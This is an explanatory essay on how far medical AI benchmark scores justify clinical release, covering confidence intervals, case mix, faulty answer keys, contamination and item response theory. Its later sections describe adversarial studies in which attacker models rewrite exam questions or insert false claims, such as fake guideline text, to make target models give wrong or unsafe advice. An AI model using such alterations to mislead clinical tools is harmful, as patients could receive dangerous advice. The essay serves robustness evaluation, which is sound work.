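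A weak correlation between benchmark scores and severe errors can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean the models are unsafe. If five models all made two or three severe errors per 10,000 uses, their scores might not predict such small differences, yet every model might still be safe enough. The lack of correlation among NOHARM's leading models is therefore a reason to distrust benchmarks for ranking them, while the concern about harm comes from their error rates.

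### Whether a validated benchmark stays valid for new models

Frequent model updates weaken evidence about benchmarks as well as evidence from monitoring. Kim and Yoon's search ended in January 2025, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among their best performers. Leading general models have since reached 94–97% on MedQA. Kim and Yoon estimated their correlation across much weaker models with widely spread scores, so it is of very little use for choosing between a model that scores 94% and one that scores 97%.

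A newer test on which models score well below the maximum may still not separate the best ones. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* penalizes missing a serious condition seven times as heavily as needlessly escalating a harmless one. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 73.5, but 900 cases were not enough to separate it from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 or two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. A hospital could use such a test to rule out weaker models, but would have to choose among those five on other grounds.

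Developers may also start training for a benchmark once it matters to buyers. AMBOSS is not the only company already advertising its NOHARM results. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) promotes the clinical AI of Doximity, where Phull is chief medical officer. Because developers might train on the test, Wu and colleagues keep part of it private. Scores on the public and private parts had a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers gave two models the public answers, both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so memorised answers would be easy to spot.

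Training a model in the habits that NOHARM rewards, such as naming every test and follow-up a specialist might want, would be harder to spot. NOHARM limits this tactic by penalising overlong answers and harmful recommendations, and some of the training would also help patients. But after such training, a higher score would no longer imply the general improvement that went with higher scores in earlier models.

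The kinds of severe errors models make can also change as they improve. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer severe errors, but a larger share of them will be wrong recommendations. A doctor reviewing a draft can catch a dangerous drug more easily than a missing test. For a patient without a doctor, a confident instruction to take the wrong drug may be worse than a missing suggestion. Two models with the same score could therefore carry different risks, depending on who reads their answers.

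Medicine also changes, as Alaa and colleagues accept, so an answer key can become wrong when guidelines are revised. Validating benchmarks in hospitals, as they propose, would help only if hospitals repeated the validation for each generation of models.

A hospital could do so by predicting the new model's clinical results before seeing them. Suppose its experience with earlier models suggests that a model scoring 95 will make severe errors in 1–3% of cases. The hospital would run the new model in shadow deployment on several hundred cases and have clinicians count the severe errors. If the rate were 6%, the hospital could no longer rely on the old pass mark to justify release, even if the new model had scored 98.

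## What a pass rate shows about cases outside the test

A hospital that counts severe errors in several hundred cases wants to estimate how common they are in the many thousands it has not checked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the assumption behind such an estimate, which is that the test questions are a random draw from a much larger population of questions. For a release decision, that population must also match the cases the model will be used on. Medical benchmarks rarely meet this condition, because exam writers don't sample a hospital's patients to produce their questions. Even a test that does meet it leaves a good deal of doubt about the unchecked cases.

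### A random sample of the hospital's own cases

Suppose a hospital draws 500 patient messages at random and its model answers 496 correctly, the same count that Doctronic reported for its past cases. The observed error rate is 0.8%, but another random 500 would give a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%, or about 200 to 2,000 errors over 100,000 uses. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate.

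The choice of interval formula matters when a score is nearly perfect. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. Here it gives 0.02% to 1.6%, and the upper end is too low. For a perfect score the interval has zero width, which would mean that 500 correct answers prove the model never errs. In simulations with 100 questions, reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's gives 0.3% to 2.0% for this hospital. The figures of 0.2% to 2.0% come from the Clopper–Pearson method, whose intervals Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide, but the upper end matches Wilson's to one decimal place.

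If a model answers n random cases without an error, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of no errors when the true error rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. For 500 correct answers out of 500, the limit is 0.6%. A perfect score on MedQA's 1,273 English test questions would give a limit of about 1 in 425, and only for questions like MedQA's. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

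### Setting a pass mark that allows for luck

If a hospital wants 95% accuracy and requires only a score of 95% on a 500-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 94% will pass about one time in five. The hospital can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 95%. The table gives the scores a model would need, using a one-sided interval because only the lower end matters.

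| Questions in the test | Errors allowed | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 500 | 16 | 96.8% |
| 1,273 | 50 | 96.1% |
| 5,000 | 224 | 95.5% |

With 500 questions, the 94% model would now pass about three times in a thousand. However, a model with a true accuracy of 97%, which is good enough, would fail about a third of the time. It would almost always pass the 5,000-question test. Developers, who are most able to pay for large tests, therefore have a reason to want them too.

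### When the mix of cases changes

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. A model that is right on 98% of common cases and 70% of atypical ones would score 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2% on a test where 90% of cases are common. At a referral hospital where 40% of patients are atypical, the same model would score 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 70 = 86.8%. Its errors would rise from 48 to 132 per 1,000 cases.

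Language models handle some kinds of medical case better than others. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on cases from 38 specialties that patients and doctors had discussed online. The models did consistently better in emergency medicine and gastroenterology than in paediatric surgery or dentistry, so a children's surgical unit would be unwise to rely on the overall score.

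A hospital that knows its own mix can reweight the results, as in the sum above, but the precision of the answer is limited by the estimate for the rarer group. A 500-question test with a 90/10 mix contains 50 atypical cases. If the model gets 35 of them right, its true accuracy on atypical cases could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so its accuracy at the referral hospital could be anywhere from about 81% to 91%. Adding typical cases to the test would barely narrow that range. Adding atypical cases and correcting for their number afterwards would work much better.

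Often the hospital knows its mix of cases only roughly, but it can still set a limit on the error rate. If no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most k times the test's. At the referral hospital, atypical cases are four times as common as in the test, so a test error rate of 4.8% means an error rate of at most 19.2% in use. The actual figure is 13.2%. For the model that got 496 of 500 right, the upper limit on the error rate would rise from 2.0% to 8%.

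These calculations assume that the model does equally well on a given kind of case wherever it occurs, but atypical patients at one hospital may be quite unlike those at another. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of cases that the test left out. If 5% of messages are of a kind missing from the test, and the model is right on 98% of the others, its overall accuracy could be anywhere between 93.1% and 98.1%. For this reason, McKinney and colleagues suggest that studies of actual patients use consecutive cases, which include the equivocal presentations that hand-picked cases tend to omit.

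### Errors of different severity

Counting every error equally is most misleading when the dangerous cases are rare. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in 5% of notes, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

The hospital could instead weight errors by the harm they might do. Suppose two models each make ten errors in 500 cases. All of model A's errors are minor, while model B makes eight minor errors and two that could kill. If a severe error counts 100 times as much as a minor one, A's total is 10 and B's is 208. Almost all of the difference comes from two cases. Although A made no severe errors in the test, its severe error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and B's could be as low as 0.05%. Weighting gives more importance to the most harmful errors, but it also requires a larger test because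 the totals depend so heavily on rare events.

Scoring rules can also hide how severe an error is. LiveMedBench gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, but the score for a case cannot fall below zero. An answer with a potentially fatal recommendation can therefore score the same as one that is merely useless. A safer release criterion would set a separate limit on severe errors that applies regardless of the average score.

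### Questions that resemble each other

The intervals above treat each question as a separate piece of evidence. Ten questions about the same patient provide less evidence than ten about different patients, because one error about that patient may cause the model to miss all ten. If questions come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n questions provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated ones.

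With 50 patients, ten questions about each and a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same patient, 500 questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score would then be about 3.3% instead of 0.6%. On a real reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, was three times as large after accounting for grouping. NOHARM's overlapping tasks have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues add that the usual correction for grouping is itself unreliable in small tests.

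### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing test results, notes that a model's score can change between two runs of the same test by more than the reported gap between two models.

An average score does not show whether a model fails consistently on certain questions or occasionally on any of them. A model that always fails the same 25 of 500 questions and one that fails any question one time in 20 would both score about 95%. A hospital can avoid using the first model on the topics it gets wrong, but the second could fail any patient, including a parent whose exact message it answered correctly in the test. Running each question five times would distinguish them, because the second model would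 fail at least once on about 23% of the questions, compared with 5% for the first.

Running each question more than once also makes the average more precise, up to a point. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and further runs can never bring the total reduction above two-thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so only adding questions can reduce it.

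McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators can make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Miller advises against this unless evaluators want to study the model at the lower temperature, because the change affects the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. Miller's advice seems right for a release test, since the hospital should test the model at the temperature it will use with patients.

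### Wrong answer keys

Benchmark writers make mistakes too. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a written case. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each case and a program to compute the answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had a newer model recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers five times, without seeing the originals, and kept the results on which the runs largely agreed. At least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. One came from a program that counted part of a coma score twice, and another included a correction for high blood sugar although the patient's blood sugar was low.

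Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Because these were the most disputed cases, the figures do not describe the whole benchmark. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones. A hospital that required a score of 95% on the original version would have rejected every good model.

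MedQA seems to have far fewer bad answers in its key than the other three medical benchmarks in one recent study. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve main models on 3,076 questions from the four benchmarks. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer over the one in the key. Only 12 of the 107 came from MedQA, or 0.9% of its questions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinicians checked these verdicts, and models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

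Removing all 125 doubtful questions left the twelve models in the same order, so wrong answer keys may have little effect on a shortlist. They matter much more when the pass mark is near 100%. If 0.9% of MedQA's keys were wrong, they would add as many apparent errors as the hospital's model made in all its 500 cases. A model could then score above 99.1% only by agreeing with some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

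### Choosing the best of many models

Part of the top scorer's lead on a test is usually luck. If a company tries 20 versions of its chatbot on the same 500 questions, and each version's true accuracy is just under the required 95%, any one version has about a 3.5% chance of reaching the stricter pass mark of 484. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%, and the company can submit that one.

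Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, which lowers the risk that the best one scored well by chance. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that, under a range of plausible assumptions, choosing among 27 related versions requires the same correction as choosing among 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They used 27 because Meta had privately tested that many versions of Llama 4 on one platform before a release. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried.

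*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this effect inflates the winning score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks, mostly of software engineering, customer service and instruction following. The same effect can occur in medical benchmarks. Nananukul and Kejriwal had groups of models vote on each answer. The best of all 495 possible groups of four scored 89.4%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, but they selected and scored that group on the same questions. They treat the 1.1-point gain as an upper limit on what voting could achieve.

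The choice of prompt can matter even more. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared older medical models with the general models they came from. The medical models won 9.4% of comparisons when both sides had a suitable prompt and only statistically significant leads counted as wins. They won 70.5% when the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead as a win.

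A model can score highest partly by luck, even when the questions are kept secret. A hospital should choose a model on one set of questions and then test it on another set that played no part in the choice.

### Contamination

If a model has memorised some of the answers, its score on the remaining questions is a better guide to new cases. Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA. Suppose a model with that score had memorised a quarter of the questions. All its errors would then fall among the other three-quarters, where its error rate would be 2.6%/0.75, or about 3.5%. When a score is near 100%, even substantial memorisation changes it very little, but can make the error rate noticeably lower than it is on the questions the model hasn't memorised.

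Companies seldom disclose their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four answer options and asked them to write the question. The best models produced a recognisable version of about a quarter of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

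Easy questions must account for some of that 7.4-point gap, because they are simpler both to answer and to guess from their options. Even if memory explained the whole gap, a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions would gain less than two points overall. That is too little to explain scores in the nineties, but enough to change the result for a model close to the pass mark. The method could also miss questions that a model has memorised but cannot reconstruct. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports more direct evidence that models retain some material from the medical questions they are trained on. Models fine-tuned on medical question sets could regenerate 14% to 21% of answer options that researchers had removed.

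Another approach is to compare cases from before and after a model's training cutoff. On LiveMedBench, 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoff than on the whole set. The largest drop was 3.99 points. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses published case reports, many of them with images. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on reports from before its cutoff and almost ten points lower on later ones.

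A drop like this could mean that the model had memorised older cases or did not know about newer medicine. Yan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by letting models look up medical sources. GLM-4.5 scored 22.5% on the full set and 16.2% on cases from January 2026, which rose to 20.5% with sources. This suggests that missing knowledge caused much of its drop, although sources might have helped with older cases too. GPT-5.2 regained only 0.3 of the 2.4 points it had lost when given sources.

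The absence of a drop does not rule out contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) eliminated such drops on coding and general knowledge tests just by having a language model rephrase the questions. LiveMedBench also uses language models to rewrite its cases, so its results may understate contamination.

Hospitals can defend against this fairly simply by testing on recent cases they have never published. These cases would also involve current drugs and guidelines, so a low score would be a problem for the hospital whichever explanation was right.

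### What item response theory adds

Two models can both score 80% even if one missed the hardest questions and the other missed easy ones. Item response theory, which examiners have long used for human tests, accounts for which questions each candidate got right. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 71 language models and 1,100 medical questions, 100 in each of 11 topics. The study kept 645 questions after dropping those that did not seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic.

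Their version gives each model an ability θ in each topic, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The question's discrimination sets how sharply that chance changes around that point. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being right, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which model is better.

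The theory also explains why saturated tests are so uninformative. The information a question gives about a model's ability is a² × P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is greatest when P is 50%. For equal discrimination, one such question gives about as much information as five with a P of 95%, or 25 with a P of 99%. A short test of hard questions can therefore distinguish between leading models better than a long test of easy ones.

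Luo and colleagues tested whether their estimates carried over to new questions. They used 57 of the models to estimate the questions' properties, then estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the questions and predicted which of the other 20% it would get right. These predictions were right 83.3% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without a simple comparison, such as predicting that a model will get a question right whenever most others did. Rankings based on the method also matched outside benchmarks slightly better than rankings by plain accuracy, but none of the improvements was statistically significant on its own.

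Separate topic scores may be more useful to a hospital than the overall score, because the hospital can give more weight to the work it does, as in the reweighting of common and atypical cases. GPT-5 led in eight of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, twelfth overall, scored well above it in communication. That result is less certain because only 31 communication questions remained after screening.

Item response theory does not remove the need for a representative sample. It estimates a question's difficulty from how other models answered it, so a new kind of message from a parent has no known difficulty. The formula also assumes that models do better on easier questions, but some did not. Codex-mini got 88.5% of the easiest group right and 98.1% of the next easiest. Luo and colleagues warn against treating their ability scores as sufficient evidence for clinical use.

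### Average performance and the worst case

People who cite a pass rate may be making any of three claims, and each needs different statistics.

The most modest claim based on a pass rate is that the model will do about as well, on average, on similar cases outside the test. A confidence interval can support this claim if the cases are a random or consecutive sample, clinicians have checked the answer key, and the calculation accounts for related questions. An ordinary MedQA score supports it only for exam questions.

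To estimate a model's average accuracy on a different mix of patients, evaluators can reweight its benchmark results by how common each kind of case will be. They need a good estimate of those frequencies and the model's accuracy on each kind of case, with a separate uncertainty interval for each. It is often easier to collect a new sample. Testing the model on a few hundred consecutive cases from the hospital that will use it avoids most of the assumptions that reweighting requires.

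An average cannot support a claim about the worst case. Suppose 30,000 random conversations pass without a failure, which limits the error rate to 1 in 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a newborn with a fever, the chatbot could give dangerous advice in every such conversation and still be within that limit. In a hospital group with 10,000 conversations a month, that would affect about one baby a month.

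A hospital can put an upper bound on the error rate in its worst-served group by testing each group separately. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in one group is below 1%, it needs about 300 cases without a failure. To have the same confidence about 20 groups at once, it needs about 600 such cases in each, or 12,000 in all. Even then, each bound applies only to the average within a group, and the tests cover only the groups that somebody thought to define.

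Testing a random sample of messages cannot put a useful limit on how badly a model might handle a single patient message, because there are far too many possible messages. Engineers can sometimes establish such a limit by checking every possible input, or by taking the decision away from the model, as UpDoc does. For free conversation, the best available method is adversarial testing, which searches for changes to a message that make the model fail. Each failure found proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but finding none does not limit how bad the worst case could be.

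## What happens when benchmark questions are altered

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) applied fuzzing, the software testing practice of feeding a program strange inputs until something breaks, to medical benchmarks. One language model, the attacker, rewrote MedQA questions to make a second model, the target, answer them incorrectly. The attacker could add only patient details that appeal to stereotypes, and it had to leave the right answer unchanged. After each failed attempt, it read the target's reasoning and tried again, up to five times.

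In one example, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his parents are immigrants who rely on herbal remedies, that he often goes to hospital with minor complaints, and that his family has a history of thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease. GPT-3.5 then changed its answer to a different blood disorder. But the family history is real evidence about the boy, even though his test results still pointed to sickle cell disease.

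GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as high as the average human examinee (76.6%) after five attempts per question. Ness and colleagues also checked whether individual failures were due to chance by comparing each altered question with 30 control versions that had the same sentence structure but harmless content. Only one of the striking cases their doctors had picked out was statistically significant. Ness and colleagues warn against using the method to prove a model safe for a clinical purpose.

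### Six ways to change a MedQA question

When later researchers gave the attacker more freedom, the models did much worse. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, July 2026) reports that models failed altered versions of 94% of the MedQA questions they had first answered correctly. The preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), describes the methods more fully.

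The 16 models began with a median score of 86%. Telling them that more than one option could be correct lowered the median to 80%, and Pan and colleagues kept this instruction for the rest of the test. For each model, they then applied six kinds of change to 100 questions it had answered correctly.

| Change | What the model sees | The right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | A statement that no option is correct replaces the correct option | Becomes the new statement |
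| Question inversion | The question asks which options are not the best | Becomes all the formerly wrong options |
| Choice expansion | Eight or nine options instead of four or five | Stays the same |
| Narrative distraction | Irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness | Stays the same |
| Cognitive bait | Sentences that favour a wrong option, for instance by saying that most colleagues would choose it | Stays the same |
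| Physiological impossibility | An impossible measurement, such as a temperature of 48 °C, and an extra option saying that the text contains false information | Becomes the extra option |

For the question about the man whose blood pressure tablet gave him a cough, answer negation would remove "build-up of bradykinin" from the options. With question inversion, the model would be asked what is not causing the cough, and its answer would count as correct only if it named all three other options.

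Another language model, o3, chose the changes. It had up to five rounds per question and started from the original wording each time. It used one or two changes in the first three rounds and could combine more in the last two. It was given the tested model's earlier answers and stopped as soon as that model answered incorrectly. Most models failed within three rounds.

The paper calls the 94% a median in the text and a mean in a caption. The median seems more likely, because proprietary models lost 86.7% of their correct answers and open-source models lost 98%, which would put the mean over all 16 models at about 91% or 92%. The most robust model, o4-mini, lost 69%. Question inversion was the most damaging change and on its own made models fail 60% of the time on average.

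### The same method on HealthBench

Pan and colleagues repeated the exercise on free-text answers. They drew 200 cases from HealthBench Consensus, and two physicians removed any criterion without a clear pass or fail, which left 192 cases. The best model, o3, scored 42% before any changes. For each case, the attacker picked one criterion that the model's answer had met, then altered the user's message once with a distracting story, a biased cue or an impossible measurement. The model failed if its new answer no longer met that criterion. The six best models failed 76% of the time on average.

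This alteration is closer to clinical use than an inverted exam question. The parent of the feverish baby might well mention that a neighbour's baby had the same thing and was fine by morning. If the chatbot then stops telling the parent to go to hospital, that is a serious and realistic failure.

However, the 76% counts every criterion equally. If the attacker had targeted the criterion for listing the signs that call for an ambulance, a chatbot that no longer lists them would fail even if it still sends the baby to hospital. Long answers also tend to gain and lose minor points whenever the user rewords a message. A comparison with harmless rewordings of the same length, like the controls in MedFuzz, would show how much of the 76% is due to the misleading content.

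In a separate test of bias, Pan and colleagues used 415 clinical scenarios and counted any change in a model's answer as a failure. Changing the patient's identity, language or mood each altered the answer about 24% of the time. Adding a sentence meant to trigger a common bias in clinical reasoning, such as deference to a senior colleague, altered it 81% of the time. The researchers deliberately left out clinical details, so the original answer was sometimes uncertain, and a careful doctor might also change their answer after hearing a senior colleague's view. Changes based on identity are harder to defend because a patient's income should not affect a diagnosis, but some may be reasonable, such as admitting a homeless patient who could otherwise have recovered at home.

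Pan and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much biased cues matter on MedQA. They call the cues highly effective in their results but ineffective in their discussion, where they suggest that models have learned to ignore such language in exam questions.

### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made only one kind of change, which makes their results easier to interpret. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

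| Model | Original questions right, out of 68 | Altered questions right, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. If so, the drop shows that models rely on familiar patterns. This is plausible for GPT-4o and Llama, which lost nearly half their correct answers.

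But the altered question is also harder. A model has to be confident that every other option is wrong before it chooses "none of the other answers", while the original question only requires it to find the best fit. A medical student who knows that ACE inhibitors cause a cough might still wonder about fluid in the lungs when the familiar answer is missing. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to students or doctors, so we don't know how much human scores would also drop.

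The 32 rejected questions show the risk of changing questions automatically. Exam questions often ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis, so deleting the best option may make the second best a correct answer. Pan's answer negation makes almost the same change by a fixed rule, and Pan and colleagues put the validity of their more mechanical changes at effectively 100%. Bedi's results suggest that this figure is too high.

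### False claims added to a question

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models cope with false claims, such as those a patient might repeat from the internet or a hospital record might contain. They used 10,932 questions from five datasets, including MedQA. A language model wrote a false but plausible sentence supporting each wrong option, 48,889 sentences in all. The researchers ran 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different amounts of reasoning.

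With one false sentence added, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models got 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong, mostly by switching to the option that the false sentence supported. Unlike Pan's attacker, Zhou's method did not keep trying until a model failed, so the 51.5% is much closer to how often a single false claim misleads a model.

When the models saw a true sentence for the correct option alongside the false ones, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any additions. They still changed 18.7% of their originally correct answers to wrong ones, but made up for this by correcting other answers, presumably with help from the true sentence. A failure rate based only on originally correct answers does not count these corrections. Both accuracy and the failure rate matter to a hospital, because a patient who gets a wrong answer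 in place of a correct one is not helped by the model's improvement on another patient's question.

#### Who makes the claim

The source of a false claim made a large difference.

| Apparent source of the false claim | Originally correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| The patient's own belief | 18.5% |
| A plain statement with no source | 65.2% |
| A guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure | 69.5% |

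A chatbot for patients would mostly encounter claims of the first kind. A tool that reads hospital records or looks up guidelines could encounter the third kind, and seems much more vulnerable if one of those documents is wrong. The content of the claims also mattered, as models lost 64.1% of their correct answers when given invented exceptions to a medical rule, but 20.9% when given irrelevant, eye-catching details.

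Deferring to a guideline is usually sensible, because hospitals want a model to follow their own procedures even where these differ from a textbook. But a model that cannot look anything up has little way to distinguish a real local rule from an invented one. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool, its losses on a set of very hard questions fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. A smaller Gemini model still lost 40.7% with the same tool. Warning models that the added text might be false reduced losses by only 10 to 14 points.

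A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers also reviewed 89 answers that models had given after reading a false claim. They judged that 34 (38.2%) were wrong, had adopted the claim and could cause serious harm. This percentage can't be generalized to all answers given after a false claim, because the sample seems to have contained an unusual number of failures. At least 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% of all answers in the single-claim test.

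#### Invented details and false assumptions

Other studies have tested whether models detect false information in a question. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists several in a review of the field. Omar (2025) tested models with fabricated clinical details and concluded that the models were highly vulnerable. Chen (2025) studied what happens when a model's tendency to be helpful leads it to go along with a false request. Zhu (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, used cancer patients' questions that rest on a false assumption.

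Some altered questions test whether a model accepts a false assumption, a failure that multiple-choice exams rarely expose. For example, a parent might ask how many hours to wait before a three-week-old baby's fever becomes worrying, which assumes that waiting is safe. A chatbot that accepts this assumption could accurately describe how long most childhood fevers last and still put the baby in danger. It should correct the parent first.

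In Zhou's data, patients' mistaken beliefs reduced accuracy only slightly, but this is only partly reassuring here. Those questions still list the correct option, which reminds the model that the patient may be wrong, while a parent's message comes without a list of options.

### What an adversarial failure rate means

Pan's 94% is the share of questions for which the attacker found at least one version that the model got wrong. A hospital needs to know how often the model fails on the versions that patients and staff send, and that rate can be far lower.

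Suppose parents could word the message about the baby in 1,000 equally likely ways. Chatbot A gives unsafe advice in response to five of them, and chatbot B in response to 400. A thorough attacker would find a failure in both and record the same result for each. In use, A would fail one parent in 200, while B would fail two in five. Even A's rate is too high for an emergency, but B is much more dangerous.

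Repeated attempts also raise the failure rate. If each altered version had a 43% chance of fooling a model, and attempts were independent, five attempts would fool it on 1 − 0.57^5, or 94%, of questions. By the same calculation, o4-mini's 69% corresponds to a 21% chance per attempt. These conversions are rough, because Pan's attacker learned from earlier rounds and used stronger combinations later. Any report of a failure rate still has to include the number of attempts, because allowing ten would produce a higher rate for the same model.

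The choice of prompts matters just as much. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to provoke bad answers with 376 prompts based on real clinical cases. About 20% of the responses from three versions of ChatGPT were inappropriate. Pan and colleagues later built a test of false statements from prompts in this collection that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed every time. Removing the easier prompts raised the failure rate for those older models from about 20% to 100%, although the models hadn't changed.

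#### From a failure rate to a risk in use

A failure rate is more useful when combined with how often the problem occurs. Suppose 10% of messages to a patient chatbot contain a false belief, and the chatbot loses 18.5% of its correct answers on those messages, as in Zhou's data. Its overall accuracy would fall by just under two percentage points. If a tool for doctors met a false guideline in 1% of cases and lost 69.5% of its correct answers there, its accuracy would fall by about 0.7 points.

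The second problem might still be worse. Patients' false beliefs vary, so the errors they cause would be scattered, whereas one wrong dose in a hospital's stored guideline would affect every patient with the same condition until somebody noticed. Both estimates also assume that results from exam questions apply to real messages, and the frequencies are invented. A hospital could measure the actual frequencies from its own records fairly cheaply.

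Even without such frequencies, adversarial results help developers find faults they can try to fix. If a model stops recommending hospital for a feverish newborn because of a remark about a neighbour's baby, developers can start work on the fault without knowing how common such remarks are. They should then test the repaired model on other kinds of remarks, since it may have learned to ignore only those about neighbours.

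### Whether the altered questions are fair

If an altered question is faulty, a wrong answer to it is not necessarily the model's error. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, two physicians checked samples of 100 altered questions for several of the changes. On MedQA, they accepted 96% of the inverted questions, 97% of those with impossible measurements and 86% of those with added options. On HealthBench, they accepted between 92% and 97%, depending on the change.

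Faulty questions are likely to be more common among the failures than in these samples, because an attacker that searches for wrong answers will also find questions with no clear right answer. Suppose 14 of 100 questions with added options are faulty. If a model misses all of those and only 10% of the other 86, about three-fifths of its apparent failures come from faulty questions. The risk grows with each round of alteration. If 4% of altered versions are faulty, a question that goes through five rounds has an 18% chance of producing at least one faulty version.

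Faulty questions could therefore explain part of the 94%, but probably well under half, since most models failed within three rounds. Some of Zhou's questions are also faulty. The panel found that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of the items it reviewed and the false claim was clinically plausible in 80.9%.

Some valid changes make a question harder for reasons that have little to do with robustness. An inverted question with five options requires five correct judgements. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, would answer the question correctly only 59% of the time, or 43% with eight options. A model with reasonable but imperfect knowledge could therefore fail inverted questions, although Pan and colleagues see such failure as a sign that models match patterns instead of understanding medicine.

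#### Doctors on the same questions

Doctors might find many of these questions difficult too, but researchers rarely test doctors on them. Pan's biased cues imitate pressures known to mislead clinicians, such as a colleague's opinion or a memorable recent case. If such a cue changed doctors' answers 60% of the time, a model's rate of 81% would look poor but not extraordinary. A rate of 5% among doctors would instead be a strong reason to keep the model out of clinical decisions.

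Zhou's panel saw the correct answer and a label on the false claim before judging whether the falsehood was clear, so its judgments don't show whether the panel would have noticed the falsehood while answering the question. A busy doctor who read the same claim unlabeled in a discharge note might well believe it.

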